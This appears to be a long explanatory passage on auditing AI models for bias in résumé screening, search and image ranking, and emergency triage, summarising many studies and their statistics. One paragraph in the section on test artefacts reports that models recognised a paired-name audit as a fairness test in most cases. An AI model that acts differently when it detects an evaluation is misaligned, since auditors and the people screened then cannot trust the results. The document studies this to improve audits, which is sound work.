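There are two likely explanations for so many changes. The model might select White names more often for some jobs and Black names more often for others, in which case results for each occupation would show gaps that the average hides. Or many decisions might be borderline, so that any small change to the input reverses them. The audit can't distinguish these explanations because every pair contained one White and one Black name. An auditor could add two controls, running the same application twice and replacing one White name with another. If about 12% of decisions change in these controls too, race isn't causing the changes, but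 who gets an interview still depends partly on chance.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have long used the impact ratio as a quick check on hiring. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may disadvantage a group. Because the rule uses a ratio, the same percentage-point gap in selection rates can pass or fail depending on what share of applicants the employer selects.

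Suppose the gap is 2.12 percentage points. If the employer selects 50% of White applicants, it selects 47.88% of Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.96, which passes easily. If it selects 8% of White applicants, it selects 5.88% of Black applicants, and the ratio is 0.74, which fails. In the second case, the selection rate for Black applicants is more than a quarter lower than the rate for White applicants.

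GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so it passes with a ratio of about 0.98. But it rejected about 10% of the Black-named candidates and 8% of the White-named ones, which made Black-named candidates about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Employers with hundreds of applicants for a job don't interview 91% of them. A test for such an employer should use the share of applicants the employer will select, because a model that passes at a lenient cut-off may fail at a strict one.

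The ratio also doesn't show how much of a difference could be due to chance. If an employer interviews 8 of 100 White applicants and 6 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, but interviewing two more Black applicants would remove the difference. An auditor should report the ratio, the gap and the range of plausible values.

The rule appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies share. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

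### Why audits reach different answers

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a consistent advantage for men in models' salary estimates. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models assessed every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. On a salary of $80,000, that is about $800 to $2,300 a year.

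GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models, put salaries for the male versions $899 higher on average when acting as a recruiter, but it gave women more interviews in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The two results are compatible, partly because the studies varied different things.

Gao and colleagues changed only the name, while Keita and colleagues also changed pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs.", and descriptions of the candidate's character and role. A male version might describe a "technical lead" and a female version a "people manager". To separate these influences, Keita's team paired male names with the female descriptions and female names with the male descriptions in 300 résumés.

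When DeepSeek acted as the recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by 1.47%, and male descriptions raised it by another 1.03%. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect, so its gap came from the descriptions. Across four models and two roles, male descriptions raised the salary in all eight cases, while the male name, title and pronouns did so in four. Some of the effect of the descriptions may be reasonable, since a technical lead and a people manager do different jobs that may pay differently. But if women's résumés or references describe the same work in less technical terms, a model that responds to the wording will still assign them lower salaries.

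Test results also depend on which output is tested. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) changed only the name or pronouns on each résumé and asked models separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were 14% more likely to hire women and generally rated them as more qualified. But most of these models recommended paying women less, though the overall difference was under three cents on the dollar. An employer that tested only the hiring question would have concluded that the models favoured women, and might then have used them to set salaries.

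Newer models can give different results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision and ranked profiles in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a gap much larger than half a point.

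A finding of no difference is informative only to the extent that the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial differences to the triage rankings and trying to recover them. The test estimated an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish it from zero. Their audit would therefore have detected a large bias in triage rankings but could have missed a small one. It also used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, so it might not reveal a bias that affects particular occupations.

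### Artefacts of the test

Some audits show the model two candidates and require it to choose one. If the candidates are equally good, the model has to choose on some other basis, and an auditor may mistake its choice for a preference between groups.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine models with publicly available weights. Each résumé came in versions that suggested one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The models compared each version with a copy that lacked the section containing the clues. When the instructions ruled out a tie, the models mostly chose whichever candidate came first, and one comparison with the Anglo versions produced an impact ratio of 0.39, which would normally look like severe discrimination. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent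 discrimination disappeared.

Letting the model declare a tie isn't always the better test, because a tie can hide a weak preference. If an employer's software has to rank applicants from first to last, that preference could decide who gets an interview. The auditor should test the format the employer uses, show each pair of applicants in both orders, and include pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as a hobby.

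The order in which candidates are listed can matter even without a forced choice. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran's five models, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or ethnicity on the same rankings, although the estimates were too uncertain to establish that the order effect was larger. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically would repeatedly give this advantage to people whose names come early in the alphabet.

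Models can also recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them one profile under four names, the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. Asked later what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The models also ranked the candidates equal when the four profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may simply reflect the matching profiles rather than hidden preferences. When the researchers made the test less obvious by mixing profiles of different quality and balancing the names across them, only 2% of the models' explanations mentioned a fairness test.

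Even that measurement depended on how the question was asked. Given a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised groups and 74% of the groups with no racial contrast.

Another error comes from comparing different applications. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and saw an apparent shift of 0.32 points against Black names, but the names were attached to different profiles. When they compared the same profiles, the shift shrank to 0.01 points.

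Tests that examine free text need to measure how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Keita and colleagues asked models to suggest ten jobs for each candidate, and the lists for the male and female versions of the same résumé often had little in common. This alone doesn't show that the models steer men and women into different careers, because in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two lists for an identical prompt overlapped no more than a male and a female list did. There was a smaller gender difference in most combinations of model and role, where the first job suggested was slightly more often managerial for men than for women.

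### Clues in résumés without names

Many employers remove names and other personal details before screening. Chen and Xiao tested whether this hides an applicant's background from a model. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and produced 31 versions of each, changing only a section on community activities and interests. No version gave a name or nationality, and all listed English as the applicant's language.

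The models identified the intended background in 76% of cases overall, and in every case where the clues were explicit. With the subtlest clues, the rate ranged from 9% for one model to 69% for another. An auditor who used only explicit clues would have found no difference between the models.

A model that can infer an applicant's background may not act on it. When the same models scored the résumés for a job, the average difference between the minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The yes-or-no shortlisting decisions are less informative because the applicants met all the essential requirements and most models shortlisted all of them. Borderline applicants would have been a better test because a small bias is most likely to change the decision about them.

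An employer could remove the activities section from résumés, but some applicants would then lose credit for relevant experience, such as running a community organisation. The schools and workplaces listed may still suggest an applicant's background.

Removing a name can itself change the score. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, submitted an underqualified applicant's résumé to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under 18 names and with the words "Name Redacted". The average score was 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, depending on the group. Comparing only the groups of names would have missed most of this effect, because scores were lower for every group. An employer that redacts only some applications could therefore favour those.

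### Fair results from a model that judges badly

A model can treat groups alike because it barely distinguishes between applicants. To test for this, Webster applied for each of three jobs with three résumés: a finance manager's, a human-resources manager's and that of a manager in a bank's fraud team. A competent screener should score a résumé much higher when it fits the job.

For the human-resources job, the free version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83 out of 100, the fraud manager's 61 and the finance manager's 24. The free version of Grok gave the same résumés 92, 92 and 89. In the earlier test with different names, Grok had given the finance and human-resources résumés the same scores for every racial and gender group, so a bias audit limited to those two résumés would have rated Grok perfectly fair.

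Webster also wrote two résumés for people in the service industry who had no experience of finance, and submitted both for a job as finance director. One was ordinary, and the other was full of financial terms used in absurd ways, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the ordinary résumé a score of 15 and the absurd one 92, which suggests it was responding to vocabulary. ChatGPT gave both low scores and noted that the second looked like satire.

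These results come from a few résumés and from consumer chatbots available in 2025, so they are weak evidence of which company's model is better today. The test is still useful, since an employer can run it in an afternoon with résumés from its own files. The employer should do this before interpreting any bias audit, because equal selection rates are no reason to use a model that can't tell an accountant from a waiter who mentions accounts.

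### General models and a purpose-built one

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data. All four researchers worked for Eightfold, the company that makes Match Score. They took about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, removed names and contact details, and checked each model's scores against whether the candidate had reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire.

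Match Score predicted these outcomes better than the general models did. Given a randomly chosen successful candidate and a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, it would rank the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general models. Its selection rates were also more even across racial groups. Its lowest impact ratio for any group was 0.957, while the general models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809.

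The comparison has other weaknesses besides who ran it. Interviews and offers show what employers decided, not how well the candidates would have done the job. A model trained on past hiring decisions has an advantage in predicting similar ones. If recruiters could see Match Score when they made their decisions, which the paper does not rule out, the score may also have influenced the outcomes it predicted.

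The researchers counted a candidate as selected if their score was at or above the model's median. By this measure, Match Score selected about two thirds of candidates in most racial groups. Few employers interview that large a share of applicants, and the ratios could be considerably lower at a stricter cut-off.

The cause of the general models' gaps is also uncertain. The candidates were real people with different experience who had chosen which jobs to apply for, so this was not a paired test. GPT-4o selected 59.3% of Native American candidates and 76.6% of Asian candidates, which gives its lowest ratio, 0.774. Its rates for Black and White candidates were much closer, at 65.9% and 68.5%. With the names removed, these gaps might come from inherited associations with other details in the résumé, from differences in relevant experience, or from both. The margin of error on the 0.774 ratio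 was 0.071, so the true ratio could be above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

The study gives employers good reason to question using a general chatbot when a specialised model might perform better, but it doesn't show that specialised models are fair in general. Amazon once trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of its own hiring data, and abandoned it after the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". The bias came from the company's own records, not from general pretraining.

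### How far simulated audits apply to systems in use

An audit like the one by Gao and colleagues tests a model with one prompt. A commercial screening system may extract text from résumés, use embeddings to find suitable candidates, score them with a model and show a recruiter only the top of the list. Each stage can add or remove a difference between groups. Adding realistic details about the company to the prompt can also bring out biases that a bare prompt doesn't, and hardly any of these audits did this.

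A gap in a simulated audit shows that the model can respond to a name, so anyone planning to use it for hiring should check their own system. The gap doesn't show that a particular employer has discriminated. Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no difference, also warn that their result does not certify any system in use as fair.

Evidence from systems in use is scarcer, and much of it comes from vendors. Webster describes one study, by researchers affiliated with a commercial platform, of about 400,000 candidates the platform had assessed for 26 employers. The selection rate for Black candidates was 0.93 times the rate for White candidates. A figure based on many real applicants is more relevant to actual hiring than one from invented résumés, but it doesn't show how the same person would have fared under another name.

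Before using a screening system, an employer can send matched applications for its own vacancies through every stage and compare which ones reach a recruiter. Vendors may not readily give the access this requires, so the employer should secure it in the contract. Once the system is running, the employer can compare selection rates among real applicants at each stage. It can also have experienced recruiters assess a random sample of the applicants the system rejected, without seeing their scores. If the recruiters would have interviewed many of them, the system is screening poorly, regardless of its impact ratio.

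## Testing models that rank search results and people

Many recruitment systems rank applicants rather than accepting or rejecting them, and a recruiter reads from the top until she has enough people to interview. Search engines rank web pages and photographs in the same way. Testers need to examine the order of the results, because a tiny difference in scores can decide who appears on the first page.

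### From similarity to rank

An embedding model turns the query, such as a job description, and every item in the collection into vectors called embeddings. The system computes the cosine similarity between the query and each item and sorts the items from highest to lowest. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. A job description at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 with a résumé at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 with one at (1, 0), so the first résumé ranks higher. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

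Sorting discards the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose five applicants from group A score between 0.812 and 0.816, and five from group B score between 0.807 and 0.811. The group averages differ by 0.005, or less than 1%, yet group A takes the first five places.

Exposure is the attention an item gets because of its rank. A common estimate gives each rank a weight of 1/log₂(rank + 1), so first place counts as 1, second as 0.63, third as 0.50, fourth as 0.43 and fifth as 0.39. If a model ranks five résumés from group A above five from group B, group A's weights add up to 2.95 and group B's to 1.60, so group A gets about 65% of the exposure. If the recruiter stops after five résumés, group A gets all of it. Even if the two groups alternated down the list, whichever came first would get 55%.

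### Choosing a fair share of exposure

A ranking has fair exposure when each group's share of exposure matches a target share. The arithmetic is easy once someone has chosen the target, but researchers disagree about what the target should be.

One option is parity, which gives each group an equal share of the results. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, adopt it for image search because someone who searches for "a person is cooking" has not asked for men or women. Parity is harder to justify when one group has far fewer relevant items, since the system must promote weaker matches to give that group an equal share.

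Another option is each group's share of the relevant items. This keeps the ranking tied to what the user wants, but someone has to judge relevance, and that judgment may itself be biased. Tikoo (2026) makes a similar objection to trusting a retrieval system's relevance scores in *Towards FairRAG*.

A third possible target is each group's share of the population. This can correct for a collection that underrepresents a group, but it requires choosing a population. The world, the country and the people qualified for a job can give very different targets.

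*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) uses a benchmark of Wikipedia articles in which the target for a group's exposure is the average of its share of the relevant articles and its share of the world population. If 20% of the relevant articles on chemists are about women, and women are half the population, the target is 35%. A ranking that gives women 20% of the exposure would be perfectly fair if the target were their share of relevant articles, but it is 15 points short of the benchmark's target and 30 points short of parity. An exposure score therefore means little unless the tester states and defends the target.

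### Résumés ranked by embedding models

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is an early audit of embedding models as résumé screeners. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They made copies of each résumé with 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and gave every applicant the surname Williams. Three models, all built on the language model Mistral-7B, ranked the résumés against job descriptions from the same occupation.

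The researchers selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description and used a chi-square test to check whether the groups appeared equally often. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison had 27 tests. The table shows the percentage of tests with a statistically significant preference.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No clear difference |
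|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

Testing race and gender separately would have hidden how badly Black men did. The preferences also did not simply follow the make-up of each occupation. Some tests favoured women for engineering jobs, although women held only 15% of the jobs in that category.

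The names had a larger effect when the résumés contained less other information. When résumés were cut to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests showing a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and the increase came entirely from tests that favoured women. A system that searches short profiles may therefore behave differently from one that searches full résumés, even with the same model.

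The 85.1% figure is the share of tests that found a preference for White names. It doesn't measure how strong the preference was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to measure that strength. For one of the models, GritLM, the impact ratio for the top 50 places in each ranking of White and Black men averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.042 to 1.0. It fell below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, in 55.4% of rankings, and below a lower threshold of 0.666 in 20.7%.

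Those percentages should be compared with what chance would produce. If someone filled 50 places by tossing a fair coin, the ratio would average about 0.81 and fall below 0.8 in 48% of cases, because a split of 28 to 22 is uneven enough. Real rankings are not independent coin tosses, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many of the low ratios could have arisen without a preference for either race. Chance would almost never produce the most extreme ratio, a split of 48 to 2. The evidence of a consistent preference comes from the original tests, in which White men came out ahead every time.

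### Is it race or the frequency of the name?

Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black male names, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they used names of roughly equal frequency instead, the result reversed, and Black names were favoured in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that the audit shows names affect the ranking but does not establish whether the cause is social associations, name frequency or something else. The cause matters for fixing the problem but matters less to an applicant, because a model that favors common names will still rank Black applicants lower if their names are rarer in text.

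*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) extended the audit with controls. It matched names by frequency, swapped random characters in the résumés, and replaced line breaks with spaces. If replacing line breaks changes a ranking as much as changing the name does, the model is fragile, and the name test alone cannot establish racial bias.

In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) tested ColBERTv2, a search model that compares texts token by token instead of giving each text a single vector. Changing the name in a professional profile changed the profile's score by 11.4% on average. Replacing the name with an invented string changed it by 13.7%, while changing a number changed it by only 1.5%. The model was therefore sensitive to the string in the name's position, whether or not it was a real name. This does not rule out racial bias, since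 removing a recognisable name also removes its associations. Kong tested only this model, in a non-standard set-up, with only five pairs of strings for each kind of change.

### Newer embedding models

Audits that ask later chat models yes-or-no questions have mostly found either no racial gap or one favouring Black names, as Gao and colleagues did. However, a chat model's answers do not predict how an embedding model will rank résumés. Recent tests of embedding models have focused on gender.

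*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public test built from 4,019 synthetic freelancer profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. For 669 of the profiles, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in gendered wording, such as pronouns or the masculine and feminine forms of a job title. All four researchers work for Malt, a freelance marketplace, and based the profiles on patterns in its data.

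The models treated some twin profiles differently in languages with grammatical gender. An audit in English alone could miss this, because an engineer's profile in French may repeatedly reveal her sex through grammar. Larger models were not consistently fairer, and models of similar size differed markedly in fairness. The test also measured whether each model found suitable freelancers, and fairness did not necessarily conflict with finding good matches. An employer may therefore be able to switch to a fairer model without getting worse matches.

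The twins did not differ in names or career gaps, so the test covers a narrow kind of bias. A language model also judged which profiles suited which projects. People checked 80 pairs, and the model agreed with them about suitability 85% of the time, while they agreed with one another 81% of the time.

Removing gendered words from a text does not remove information about gender from its embedding. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) used an existing set of synthetic CVs in which each biography comes in two versions, one with names, pronouns and titles and one without. A classifier given embeddings of the second version identified the applicant's gender in 74.5 to 80.2% of cases, depending on which of nine embedding models produced them, compared with about 50% for guessing.

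The researchers then trained ranking models on hiring scores with a deliberate gender bias and checked how many of the 100 best applicants, by unbiased scores, reached the top 100. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the original biographies, the top 100 included 96% of the best men and 47% of the best women. With gendered words removed, it included 86% and 71%. The experiment shows that a ranking model can use embeddings to reproduce a bias in past decisions, even after someone removes gendered words from the text. It does not show that the embeddings alone would rank women lower, because the training scores were biased.

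*ConFit v2* (2025) found a related effect in a system that matches résumés to jobs. Putting gender back into the training résumés, 72% of which came from men, widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 6 to 10%.

Treating related measurements as independent can make results like these look far more certain than they are. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, measured how similar men's and women's biographies were within each of 28 professions. Comparing every man with every woman produced up to 290 million pairs for one profession. A test that treated the pairs as independent gave overwhelming evidence of a difference between two models, although their average similarities differed by only 0.0046. The pairs were not independent because the same few thousand people appeared in them repeatedly, so Yadav instead compared the models across the 28 professions.

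In some fine-tuned models, the embeddings of men's and women's biographies were much less similar than in the original model, which looked like greater bias. After Yadav centred all the embeddings on zero, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. Measuring similarity between groups is a poor substitute for running real queries and checking who ranks highest.

This evidence does not show whether the racial preferences that Wilson and Caliskan found persist in the newest embedding models, so an employer who wants to use one of these models will have to test it.

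### Image search

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested CLIP, the model that matches images to captions, on photographs from two public collections. They rewrote captions to remove any mention of gender, so that "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet", and used them as search queries. For each query they took the ten best matches and computed

(men − women) / (men + women)

where "men" is the number of images showing only men and "women" the number showing only women. The average was 0.2648 on the collection MS-COCO, with 1,000 images in each test. The paper describes this as about 6.4 men's images in ten, though its formula gives 6.3. Images showing both sexes or neither do not count.

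A score like this reflects both the model's bias and the makeup of the collection. If 63% of the single-sex images show men, about 63% of those a model picks at random will too. Comparing the results with the collection separates the two effects, which helps in deciding whether to change the model or add photographs.

The team's correction deleted the 100 numbers in each embedding that carried the most information about gender and kept the other 400. This reduced the bias score to 0.2057, which means that about 6.0 of every ten images showed men. The share of queries with the correct image in the top ten fell from 88.0% to 86.0% on MS-COCO and from 93.6% to 91.3% on Flickr30K. Deleting 400 numbers instead of 100 reduced that share to 34.2% on MS-COCO, because the numbers that carry information about gender also carry information about other things.

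*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) found that this and other corrections often made CLIP much worse at matching images with text. One reason is that the biases in CLIP's image embeddings differ from those in its text embeddings, so deleting the same numbers from both may remove the bias from one and useful information from the other.

### Rerankers and exposure-aware retrieval

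Large search systems often use a fast method to pick a few hundred candidates, then a slower model, called a reranker, to put them in a better order. Some recent rerankers generate written reasoning before scoring an item, which might help detect a one-sided list or might help justify it.

Samuel and colleagues compared three reasoning rerankers with three that do not reason, using searches of English Wikipedia. On average, reasoning made no clear difference to fairness. The exposure score, on which 1 is a perfect match with the target, stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 for every model, while the measure of relevance ranged from 0.247 to 1.000. Reasoning appeared to help in one example, where a keyword search for types of sailboats returned seven American entries in the top ten. A reasoning model replaced most of them with a more varied list that included boats from Indonesia and Palau.

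The stable score is weaker evidence than it seems because it combines eight attributes, including gender, occupation and location, and ten articles cannot cover all their combinations. That is probably why even a ranking built from the correct answers scored only 0.352. The equivalence test also treated differences below 0.05 as negligible, although the whole range of scores was less than half that. Results for single attributes are more informative. When nearly all the top articles were relevant, the reasoning model Rank1 scored 0.94 for gender but 0.83 for the location of an article's subject, which the text often does not mention.

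A reranker also cannot promote an item that the first stage left out. If the 500 candidates include hardly any articles about Africa, changing the reranker will not help much.

Tikoo tested a more direct approach, which adjusts the ranking while building it. The collection contained 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. For each question about role models or influential people in a field, a retrieval system passed five biographies to GPT-4o-mini, which had to choose people from them and cite its sources.

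| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Correctly cited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 86.5% |
| About half the places go to women | 29.2% | 87.5% |
| Exposure-aware, with a 50% target | 52.3% | 61.0% |

Groups with equal numbers of places in a ranking can get unequal exposure, because exposure depends on position. Two women in fourth and fifth place in a list of five hold 40% of the places but get only 28% of the exposure. The exposure-aware method keeps a running total of each group's exposure as it fills the list and raises the chance of choosing whichever group is behind.

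It reached its target, but the share of correctly cited answers fell by 25.5 points. Reserving places did not lower that share and more than doubled women's exposure, so it may be the better choice where the target is negotiable. Tikoo ran 80 trials of each method, with one small embedding model, one chat model and only two genders. The collection was also balanced by design. In a real collection with few women in some fields, a 50% target could reduce the share of correctly cited answers even more.

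### Documents about people and people seeking an opportunity

The image-search and Wikipedia studies ranked documents, and their findings do not transfer directly to ranking applicants. If a search for chemists shows too few women, readers get a distorted picture of chemistry, but the women in the collection are not applying for anything. Because the harm builds up over many searches, a search engine can also correct it over many searches, by varying the order so that every relevant article sometimes appears near the top.

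An applicant usually gets one ranking per job. If the recruiter reads only the first 20 résumés, the applicant in 21st place is not considered, even if her group did well on average across other vacancies. A metric that gives gradually less weight to lower ranks therefore describes hiring poorly, because who falls on each side of the cut-off matters more.

The appropriate target for group representation also differs between documents and people. A publisher ranking documents can reasonably decide to show a more balanced picture than the collection contains. For applicants, the natural starting point is each group's share of the qualified people who applied, provided the test of qualification is sound. Moving an applicant up because of her sex takes a place from somebody else and may itself be unlawful discrimination.

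### The order of checks

The order matters because an early failure can make the later results meaningless.

1. Find out how far down the list people read, and choose the target share before seeing any results. Someone who picks the target afterwards can make almost any ranking look fair.

2. Check that the ranking finds the right items. Have experts assess a random sample from the whole collection without seeing the ranks, then count how many of the good ones reached the part of the list that people read. Do this for each group, because a high overall figure can conceal a model that finds nearly all the qualified men and half the qualified women.

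3. Count the groups in the collection and at every later stage. If a group disappears before the reranker runs, test the first stage.

4. Change one attribute at a time and record how often an item crosses the cut-off. Include control changes, such as another name from the same group, an invented name and a lost line break. Test every language the system will handle, and short profiles as well as long ones.

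5. Run real queries and compare each group's exposure, and its share of places above the cut-off, with the target and with what chance would produce. Treat the query or the vacancy as the unit of evidence, because a million comparisons among the same 500 résumés are not a million independent results.

6. If a correction is necessary, repeat the second check afterwards. A balanced list of unsuitable candidates helps nobody.

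## Testing models in clinical triage and diagnosis

In triage, emergency department staff sort patients by urgency as they arrive. Paired tests are harder to interpret here than in hiring, because a patient's sex or age should sometimes change the model's answer.

### Urgency levels and the two kinds of error

Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 5 is for those who can safely wait and will need little care. Staff choose a level based on the patient's complaint, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and general appearance.

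Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than they need, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. Under-triage is usually more harmful, because someone with a heart attack may deteriorate in the waiting room. Over-triage takes a bed or a doctor away from somebody else. It can also worsen crowding, which *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* links to worse patient outcomes. A model that put everyone in level 1, the most urgent, would never under-triage, but it would be useless for deciding whom to treat first.

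Both error rates depend on who decides the correct level. Most studies use the level a nurse or doctor assigned at the time, which may be wrong. A model can match those levels closely and still be wrong about urgency, much as an accurate forecast of costs can be a poor measure of need.

### How well general models sort patients

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital and compared the models' answers with the triage levels that doctors had assigned. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. Errors are weighted by the square of their size, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

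| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as the doctor | Average shift towards urgency (levels) | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 | 2.1% |
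| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 | 3.8% |

No model came close to 0.8, the level the researchers regarded as strong agreement. DeepSeek scored highest, but nearly a tenth of its answers were unusable, for instance because it named a clinic that didn't exist. The researchers excluded those answers from the scores, but a hospital would still have had to triage those patients.

The average shift can be misleading because a model can be slightly too cautious on average and still miss most of the seriously ill. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average shift, slightly towards too much urgency. But when the researchers asked which patients needed admission to hospital, it identified fewer than a quarter of those whom doctors had admitted, while Claude Sonnet 4 identified about three quarters.

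Some of the disagreement arose because the doctors could see whether a patient was pale or struggling to breathe, while the models had only typed information. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hospital's own past cases would help GPT-4o triage 1,000 patients from an emergency department in Boston. Given only the new patient's details, GPT-4o chose the same triage level as the nurse in 56.8% of cases. A program then searched 10,000 earlier cases for the 120 with the most similar complaints, picked the 40 of these with the closest vital signs, and added them to the prompt with their triage levels. Agreement rose to 67.8%. Adding 40 examples chosen without this search did not change agreement.

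The search reduced under-triage from 31.8% to 14.3% and increased over-triage from 11.4% to 18.4%. That is 175 fewer cases of under-triage and 70 more of over-triage per 1,000 patients. If all errors of the same kind are equally serious, the change reduces total harm unless a case of over-triage does at least two and a half times as much harm as a case of under-triage.

A hospital may not need a chat model for triage. A small neural network that the team trained on the 10,000 earlier cases agreed with the nurses 67.9% of the time, under-triaged 18.8% of patients and over-triaged 13.3%. A hospital that cares a little more about under-triage would therefore prefer GPT-4o with the search, but one that weighs the two errors equally would have little reason to choose GPT-4o.

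### Reluctance to use the most urgent level

Lee and colleagues also found that models assigned level 1 less often than nurses did. Later models show the same pattern. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five of them on 9,368 cases built from records at a Boston hospital, with extra cases from the rarer levels. Nurses had put 16.8% of these patients in level 1, but Gemini-3-Flash put only 1.6% there. It rated 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients as level 2.

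Gemini's triage level was within one level of the nurse's in 92.7% of cases. This measure includes cases where the nurse assigned level 1 and Gemini assigned level 2, although the patient may need resuscitation. Anyone testing a triage model should therefore report under-triage separately for the most urgent patients.

The problem also affects ChatGPT Health, a public product launched in January 2026 that advises people on how urgently to seek care. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), researchers collected 960 of ChatGPT Health's answers to written scenarios and found that it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed cases of early respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It was much more likely to recommend less urgent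 care when the scenario played down the symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the product's first independent safety evaluation.

The same study found no significant effect of race or gender, so a bias audit alone would not have shown that the product misjudged half of the emergencies in the test.

### Changing the description of the patient

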